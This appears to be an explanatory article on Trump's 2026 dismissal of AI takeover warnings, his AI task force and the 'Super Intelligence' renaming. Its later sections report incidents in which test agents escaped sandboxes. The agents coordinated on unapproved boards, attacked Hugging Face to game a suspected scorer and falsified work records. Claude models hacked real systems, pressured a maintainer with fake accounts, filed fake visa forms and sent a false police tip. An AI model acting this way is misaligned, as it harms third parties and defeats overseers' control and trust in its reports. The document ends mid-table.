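# Trump's AI "hoax" claim and his task force's work on rogue AI agents, September to December 2026

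## What happened between September and November 2026

On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump wrote on his social network Truth Social that warnings of an artificial intelligence (AI) takeover were a hoax. On 12 November, members of a task force he had created to coordinate federal AI policy met to discuss, among other things, how companies might report cyberattacks that use AI. Two days later, International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026) covered both events under a headline about "rogue agents attacking without orders".

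Both events followed a summer of accidents with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals on their own. After an OpenAI test went wrong in July, OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed further cases in which agents had escaped their limits. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In his September posts, Trump rejected growing calls for regulation, as the news agency AFP reported in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

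The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- July: AI agents that OpenAI is testing break out of their test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- 14 September: Trump calls warnings of an AI takeover a hoax.
- 19 September: Trump announces an "AI Force", in a post that also repeats the hoax claim.
- 29 September: AI executives sign a voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".
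- 4 October: Trump names the leaders of the task force, now the "Super Intelligence Force".
- 9 October: The administration tells AI developers to disclose incidents.
- 15 October: The task force gets its charter.
- 16 October: The government issues guidance on incidents in which agents breach their operators' limits.
- 12 November: Task force members discuss how developers and critical industries might report incidents and attacks.

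Trump announced the task force on 19 September, but some reports date the announcement to 4 October, including Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). International Business Times' headline from 4 October, *Trump Expands On Plans for New Superintelligence Force* (2026), is more accurate. In October Trump gave the existing body a new name and a list of leaders, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at the head. The date affects whether Trump seems to have changed his mind about AI. A start date of 4 October, three weeks after the hoax posts, makes the task force look like a result of the White House accord. But Trump first announced it five days after those posts, and he repeated the hoax claim in the same post as the announcement.

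At the 12 November meeting, Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair and the Defence Department's technology chief, talked about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, so that work had already begun. Public knowledge of the meeting comes largely from a statement by an administration spokesperson. Reuters reported from that statement, and *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) drew on Reuters. Both accounts describe discussion but mention no decision.

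### AI agents and two kinds of attack

An AI agent runs code, uses websites or operates other software to reach a goal that a person has given it, while a chatbot only answers questions.

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. A second program gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model writes an instruction for one of the tools, and the second program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and the person who set the goal may not look at any of them.

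The operator, meaning the company or person running the agent, limits it by controlling which tools, passwords and network connections it has. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with few or no outside connections. Operators also write rules into the agent's instructions, but they rarely list every acceptable way to reach the goal. If a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests, the agent can fix the software or delete the failing tests, and both satisfy the literal request. Most shortcuts like this waste a few hours of someone's time, but one that involves breaking into another company's computers is a cyberattack, even though nobody told the agent to carry one out.

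Newspapers use "rogue agent" for an agent that takes significant harmful or unauthorised actions without instruction. The phrase suggests a revolt, but such cases can usually be explained without one, since an agent can break into a computer while still working towards the goal its operator set. An action can also be uninstructed even if the agent was told to do something similar elsewhere. For example, a company that tests hacking skills will tell an agent to break into practice machines inside a sandbox. If the agent then attacks a real website, the attack is uninstructed because the operator never gave it that target and had set limits that should have kept it away.

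A person can also use an AI agent to attack others deliberately. The attacker picks the victims, tells the agent to break into their systems, and uses or sells whatever it takes. The agent may do nearly all the technical work and choose each step itself, but a human intended the break-in.

Federal policy had addressed attackers of that kind before the hoax posts. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The provision lists the federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and it also covers people who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. It assumes that someone used the AI to commit a crime, so it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. OpenAI was running the agents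 but had not told them to attack the platform. A government worried about that sort of event needs something other than prosecuting hackers, such as rules on how developers test their agents and what they must disclose when a test goes wrong.

The difference also affects who can report an attack. When a criminal directs an agent against a bank, the criminal keeps quiet, so the bank is usually the first that could report it. Banks may hesitate because an admission can bring lawsuits or trouble with regulators. When a developer loses control of its own agent, the developer has the records of what the agent did and may learn of the attack before the victim does. It has a different reason to stay silent, since it would be reporting its own failure.

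The November agenda had an item for each of these potential reporters. Michael spoke about standards for developers. Members also discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure (sectors such as banking, energy and emergency services, whose failure endangers the public or the economy) to report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The division is rough in practice. A power company that finds an AI agent intruding in its network may be unable to tell whether a criminal sent it or a laboratory lost control of it, and would need to report the intrusion either way.

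Much of the coverage doesn't distinguish between attacks that a person directs and attacks that AI agents carry out on their own. The spokesperson told Reuters that the meeting concerned "AI-powered cyberattacks", a term that covers both. Reuters added as background that the administration was under pressure over agents that hack without human authorisation. In the copy of the story carried by the Pakistani newspaper *The Express Tribune*, that sentence links to an article about an attack directed by a person, a hacker who used AI agents to break into scores of sites.

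Later coverage described the task force's work more narrowly. Constantin wrote that it was responding to agents "attacking systems without a human telling them to", under a headline about hacks that agents "carry out themselves". A day later, a headline in International Business Times UK also described rogue agents acting without orders. There is some support for this narrower reading, since a standard for reporting "safety incidents" at AI developers would very probably cover an escaped agent. But Reuters did not report the spokesperson saying that such agents were the meeting's main subject, and the agenda item on critical infrastructure applies equally to ordinary criminals with new tools. The headlines contrast with Trump's posts more sharply than the agenda does.

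### What "Super Intelligence" means in official documents

Government documents also use different terms from the newspapers. Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Since then, federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

Elsewhere, "superintelligence" is normally one word without capitals and typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The federal term doesn't require a system to exceed human abilities. The order uses the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had already written in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting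 real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have defined. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity meets that definition. So does an AI agent, including one that has broken out of a sandbox, because a person defined its objective even if nobody foresaw how it would pursue it.

The name came from a quick, informal process. Trump proposed it at the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order cites no other consultation. The official reasoning, quoted by Giella, is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. This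 argument is promotional and includes no finding that machines have overtaken people, so it gives no reason to read the name as an admission that the feared takeover is near.

According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), agencies must from now on use the new terms in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, to the extent that the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording unless amended. That is why the June order on AI and hacking has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, while October guidance on the same sort of system uses "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach its operator's limits.

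This equivalence may not last. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence to put before Congress, along with possible changes to the definition of AI. Only Congress can change the statute. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, warned that organisations would meanwhile have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to the higher standard the term normally implies.

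Federal agencies were still using both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" in early December. Giella found a State Department page that introduced a supply-chain agreement as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. Six of the twelve science projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. The official website SI.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, also applies the new label to earlier policies. It lists a July 2025 measure on exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack", although nobody in the government used that term at the time. Searching older orders for "SI" will therefore miss most of the administration's work on AI, and searching recent ones for "AI" may miss the rest.

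The "AI Force" of 19 September, the "Super Intelligence Force" of 4 October, the "Super Intelligence Task Force" in Giella and "Trump's AI task force" in Reuters are the same task force. SI.gov also lists a White House task force on SI education, which is a separate effort that deals with schools.

The renaming order is also easy to confuse with the accord that company executives signed the same day. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats them as separate documents. The order governs the language of federal agencies, while the accord is a voluntary pledge by companies about internal controls and reviews of their models. Trump's own posting added to the confusion. Stanciuc describes two pages posted under the order's title, the second signed by Trump and six technology executives.

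A change of terminology is weak evidence of a change of policy. The same caution applies to the task force, which Trump announced while he was still calling the takeover warnings a hoax. A president can reject the idea that machines will destroy the world and still want banks to report break-ins. His officials can also ask more of AI companies than before without him changing his mind. This leaves open whether Trump changed his view, his government changed its policy, or neither happened.

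## What Trump called a hoax, and what he has said since

RTL Today counted six posts by Trump about AI on Monday 14 September. In the broadest, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In another, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the hoax more narrowly, as the belief that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone.

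The two versions differ in scope. Taken literally, "all other things bad" covers thefts committed with AI and accidental break-ins by agents as well as the robot army. Trump can hardly have meant it literally, because on the same day he took credit for stopping an AI company from doing bad things. He consistently denied that AI would take over the world or wipe out humanity. Headlines that said he called "AI safety" a hoax, such as International Business Times UK's, go further than that, though his broadest post gives them some support.

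He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and wrote that only China was happy about it. Reuters, in Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), quoted him calling opponents of the technology "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He had made data centres central to his economic plans, but most Americans opposed them, and they had become a major issue in the November midterm elections. According to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Trump also complained, without citing any statement from Google, that the company wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He was therefore defending data centre construction as well as giving his view on whether machines could take over.

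He compared the AI warnings to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's ties to Russia, to his two impeachments and to what he called "the Global Warming Scam". He regards all of those examples as political attacks. The comparisons are weak evidence about AI. The Russia investigators examined what people had already done, while a warning about AI takeover is a forecast. Climate change is a closer match because scientists also make forecasts about it, but they have measurements to support their forecasts, and Trump has dismissed the measurements too.

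Trump wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In AI policy, "guardrails" normally means rules or technical limits on what a model can do. A president can act as a guardrail only while in office and only against dangers he hears about in time, and companies had disclosed several of the summer's escapes weeks or months late.

Later that day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI. Huang was being interviewed at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and put him on speakerphone. Trump told an audience of thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster"*, for the news site Axios. The two men agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had already called the risks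 overblown. He knows the industry well, but he also has a large financial interest in it. Technology shares slipped that morning because a slower build-out of AI would mean fewer chip sales. Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also backed Trump.

### The appeals by Amodei and Altman

Trump was answering an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In the essay, published two days earlier on Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Trump had already responded on Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, when he called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force.

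Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He thought AI could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei conceded that OpenAI's agents had hurt no one and done little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

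He proposed three measures:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside inspectors access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
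- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that "pacing" meant companies would take long enough to make a model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It did not mean halting training. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

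Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported Amodei the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He acknowledged that going slower would have drawbacks, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". His reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), was that the public needed to be confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. In a further statement he named two dangers, which Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, summarises as losing control of powerful systems and concentrating power over AI in a few hands. Constantin (2026) adds that Altman did not intend to wait for Congress before slowing down, but wanted the government's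 help with international coordination.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in the days before the essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. It also reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in those days to strengthen the safeguards.

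Trump's replies can be combined into an argument against regulation: the takeover is a fiction, so there is nothing to guard against; restrictions would let China win; and no industry honestly asks for rules that would ruin it, so the executives must have a hidden motive.

### Whether the takeover is a fiction

In the passages that the news agencies quoted, Trump gave no technical reason for thinking a takeover is impossible. The word "hoax" implies both that the warnings are false and that somebody is using them to deceive the public, but a forecast can be wrong without anyone having lied.

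The evidence Amodei cites falls well short of proving a takeover. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could break into systems outside their assigned task, and Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Concluding that agents will control the internet also requires assuming that their abilities will keep growing quickly, that developers will fail to correct the behaviour, and that defenders will not keep up. Amodei's window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge his forecast. Even if it came true, a botnet would be a long way from human extinction. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards, but that is a further prediction.

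A sceptic can therefore accept everything Amodei reports about July and still think his prediction too pessimistic. Huang's view that the risks are overblown is consistent with that. The word "fiction" is harder to defend, because agents had already done a small version of what Amodei fears when they acted together, without orders, against a real company.

The charge of deception is weaker still. Trump blamed Democrats for stoking the panic, and his adviser David Sacks had suggested with his podcast co-hosts that it was a "psyop" tied to the elections. But OpenAI itself had disclosed that it lost control of its agents, and a company would be unlikely to invent such an embarrassing failure. Coxon gave up his job before he spoke out. On the day of Trump's posts, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries and companies to act against what he called "unprecedented risks". It's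 hard to see how a single plot would serve all of these people, though they could all be mistaken.

### Whether regulation would help China

Trump said the United States must not lose the AI race to China. He said Xi Jinping, China's president, had just declared that his government would not obstruct AI. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Reuters reported the claim alongside an article published the day before by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, which warned that AI endangered the country's security. Chen mostly feared that foreign powers would use AI against China, and he named American models with strong hacking skills. He also called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". If China's government shares that view, it may be unwilling to slow down even if it worries about AI.

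Anthropic had itself made a better case for this part of Trump's argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company on why an agreement to slow AI would be harder to police than a treaty on nuclear missiles. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Nuclear inspection systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time for AI.

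Amodei replies that the United States would not necessarily lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. The essay alone doesn't establish this. If American companies spend an extra year or two on safety and Chinese companies don't, the Americans stay ahead only if their lead was longer than that or if something else holds the Chinese back. Anthropic has proposed ways to hold them back in a paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies are far ahead because governments have tightened controls on the advanced chips that reach Chinese laboratories and have stopped those laboratories from training their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. In the other, governments have done neither, and China is close behind. Whether a slowdown is safe would then depend on the Trump administration's export policy, which the companies don't control.

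Trump's worry about China gives him a reason to oppose Amodei's limits on how fast companies may improve their models, since the companies could lose ground to a foreign rival. He has very little reason on those grounds to oppose the incident reporting that his task force discussed in November, because having to tell the government that an agent has escaped takes some staff time but doesn't make the model less capable.

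### The motives of companies that ask for regulation

Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked when, "in the History of Business", the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He was assuming that the proposed rules would ruin the companies. Amodei had asked for inspectors, common standards and a slower pace, and had said that model training would continue. That would be expensive, but it is hard to see why it would bankrupt a company whose competitors faced the same rules.

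A more serious suspicion is that the rules would benefit the companies proposing them. A leading company may like a slowdown because it keeps the others behind. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei published his essay. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Amodei also wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Regulators would usually be wary of competitors agreeing on how quickly to improve their products.

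Karpf's suspicion and Trump's are inconsistent, because the rules can't both help Anthropic and bankrupt it. If they would ruin the company, Amodei is asking for them against his own interest, which is a reason to think him sincere. Trump also concludes that the government should leave the industry alone, while Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

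Amodei's record suggests that his support for AI regulation wasn't new. His essay links to testimony on the subject that he gave to a Senate committee in July 2023. In June 2026, three months before Trump described him as "now pretending", he was asking for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A long campaign can still be self-interested, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it. But his motives for inviting in outside inspectors don't affect the proposal's merits, such as whether the inspectors would catch safety failures.

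### What Trump did not deny

In his attack on Amodei, Trump conceded that AI companies could do harm. He wrote that his administration had stopped "AI 'people'" such as Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", which implied that the government could step in before harm happened and had already done so. He didn't say what the things were. The Associated Press mentioned as background that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Trump attributed the danger to the people who run AI companies and didn't mention the possibility that an agent might do something its developer never wanted.

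Trump rejected the conclusion that Amodei and others drew from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but in the quoted passages he does not deny that the attack happened.

Trump said more on Saturday 19 September, when he announced the AI Force in a post that ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reported the same day. He promised that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it". It would also "be looking for BAD", and could do that "very easily, with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Earle's *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (2026), in the New York Post, quotes the next sentence: "For this purpose, I am forming the AI Force". The body that later became the Super Intelligence Force therefore had the job of looking for harm from its first day. ABC News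 found its tasks unclear and noted that a new branch of the armed forces, like the Space Force to which Trump compared it, would need an act of Congress.

Earle's version mentions only criminal justice, but the original also includes the word "Civil". In a civil suit, a victim may be able to win damages from a company that was merely careless, without showing that anyone meant to commit a crime. Existing law could therefore cover some accidents with agents as well as crimes committed with them. But courts usually act after the damage, and victims can sue only if they know which developer was running the agent. Trump's promise to look for harm using existing law doesn't address these limits, but rules on reporting could.

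The same post repeated the hoax claim in different words. In the passage Earle quotes, Trump lists "Hoaxes" that he blames on Democrats, from Russia and Ukraine to global warming, and ends with "the decimation, or destruction, of AI". Taken literally, the last item is an attack on AI, whereas on Monday he had used "hoax" for the idea of AI attacking humanity. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* stayed close to his wording and reported that he had listed the decimation of AI. ABC News and Earle both took him to mean the fears about AI, which is the natural reading after a week of such posts. On either reading, he was still treating the warnings as a political campaign against the industry, and he saw no conflict between that and creating a new body to watch for wrongdoing.

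### Trump's words after the announcement

Ten days later, on the day of the September accord, Trump received Amodei, Musk, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and other technology leaders at the White House. As he took questions afterwards, a reporter called out that Trump had also called AI a hoax and began to ask "why should…". Staff started moving the press out, and Trump did not answer. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question*, presents this as an escape from a question Trump did not want, but also writes that the event was already winding down and that Trump may not have understood how awkward the question was. His silence is therefore poor evidence either way. The guest list is better evidence, because it included the man he had accused two weeks earlier of posing as an angel.

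Wilkins adds that Trump had voiced concern about the dangers of AI before he became the leading opponent of regulating it, but Basu calls him an enthusiast for fast AI development "from the start". If Wilkins is right, the hoax posts were a change of position, and any later softening would be partly a return to what Trump used to say.

His language about guardrails did change. On 14 September he wrote that AI needed no guardrails except a strong president, and that Xi would do nothing to hold the technology back. In November he discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details. According to the Chinese account of the talks, both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

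A joint guardrail would at least be a restraint other than the president himself. Trump had also given China's refusal to slow down as a reason for America not to slow down, and that reason becomes much weaker if China accepts limits too. But without details, nobody can tell which dangers the guardrails would address. The two governments might want limits on AI in weapons, or on hackers who use it, while thinking a machine takeover absurd. Trump's remark in Shenzhen is therefore better evidence of his willingness to accept restraints on AI than of whether he now believes the warnings he called a hoax.

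## AI agents that attacked systems without being told to

The attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei cited in his essay and Trump did not dispute, grew out of a test of hacking skill. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data the software protects. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

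Much of what outsiders know about the next few days comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and work records, including their written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another on a message board OpenAI had not approved. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

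### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness they had to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours the agents on the board could produce correct flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to understand and fool the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked. METR concluded that this was a stronger motive than stealing the answers.

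The agents attacked a real company to get around a suspected check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Many of their runs ended early the next day, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

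The attackers were a small share of the agents that OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

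Defense One (2026) reported that agents had disguised their actions and sacrificed themselves. METR's findings support both statements, though the details are less dramatic. The agents that sacrificed themselves ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk, and some of their runs crashed as a result. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. The falsified entries METR found were small trials. In every case METR saw, the agents said they aimed to trick the automated scorer, and none mentioned deceiving people.

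OpenAI later said the incident involved four accounts on four services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). One victim was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. METR did not assess the full extent of the damage because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover this.

Under the agreement, OpenAI also chose the dates METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The large numbers, such as 1,200 and 700, are estimates. The evidence for the motive is stronger, because the agents under investigation wrote repeatedly and explicitly about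 the scorer.

### What OpenAI's agents did before July

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI's researchers disclosed that agents had worked together to break into the systems supporting the company's own hacking tests, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face in July (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI says a model first gained administrator control of one of those systems on 26 June. According to the same presentation, agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. METR repeats the May date but did not check it. Agents were already evading their isolation by using these boards, but nothing published about the boards suggests that Hugging Face was a target in May.

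Agents met on a German-language programming wiki, among other places. They made more than 15,000 edits to it in May, trading tactics and ways to evade restrictions, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki*. This left the volunteer site with thousands of pages of their messages to clean up. When a moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them, the agents made backup pages, SiliconANGLE reported. Researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site, which one expert considered an attempted hack.

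The Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman then found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites in a similar way. They wrote that the behaviour "falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam". That seems fair for most of it. The agents took over other people's websites for their own messages, but mostly by using editing and posting functions open to everyone.

### The federal websites

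On 25 September, four days before the September accord, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the agents had collected public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC passwords, seen private information or changed anything. It said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, in which agents looked up answers on websites they treated as authoritative.

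Transluce, an independent laboratory that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently run by OpenAI had made a rudimentary attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at government sites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

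Neither OpenAI nor Transluce described any successful tampering, but some coverage made the agents' actions sound worse than they were. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), which carried a New York Times report, named the Education Department, the SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau. "Meddle" suggests that agents altered something at all three. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) is more exact. DiMolfetta also notes that former officials warned in August that agents might accidentally intrude on government systems.

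The incidents also mattered to the government because they happened without OpenAI's knowledge, and an outside laboratory found the one attempted hack.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, so some of the systems it attacked belonged to real organisations. As is standard in such tests, Claude ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models.

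Claude's code took login details from one victim, a security company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another test, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after later determining that it was in an account with "no connection" to the exercise.

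At first Anthropic blamed human error. The Decoder reported that the company attributed the incidents to faulty infrastructure and operations, and argued that the models had reasonably mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. By September Anthropic was more critical of the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it faulted them for "biased reasoning", meaning that they read the evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and for "recklessness".

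A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes it harder to blame such attacks on the set-up alone. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, deliberately leaving internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that the model attacked just as often in replays of the scenario where it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

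In the case that most directly provoked the White House, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 applications for visitor and other temporary visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the forms were incomplete and that the model went to the live site after practice versions failed to load. These two details are less certain than the rest because they come from a small trade site.

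During another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which retells Bloomberg's reporting. The model had been told to carry out tasks on randomly chosen websites without creating accounts or buying anything. In the tip, it claimed to remember a person near the scene who matched the description, although the police website gave no description. It left the contact details blank, and the message was marked as spam.

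Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these cases with others in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or accessed data behind a paywall. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact". The task force's leaders called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies that reporting was compulsory. Both descriptions are defensible. Twenty unprocessed forms do little damage, but a person who knowingly filed false visa applications or invented a murder witness could expect a police investigation.

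Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### How long disclosure took

The delays varied from about a day to about eight months. These are the cases with known dates, all in 2026:

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
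| First Claude break-in | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude break-ins | From April | Anthropic, in a review begun on 23 July | 30 July |
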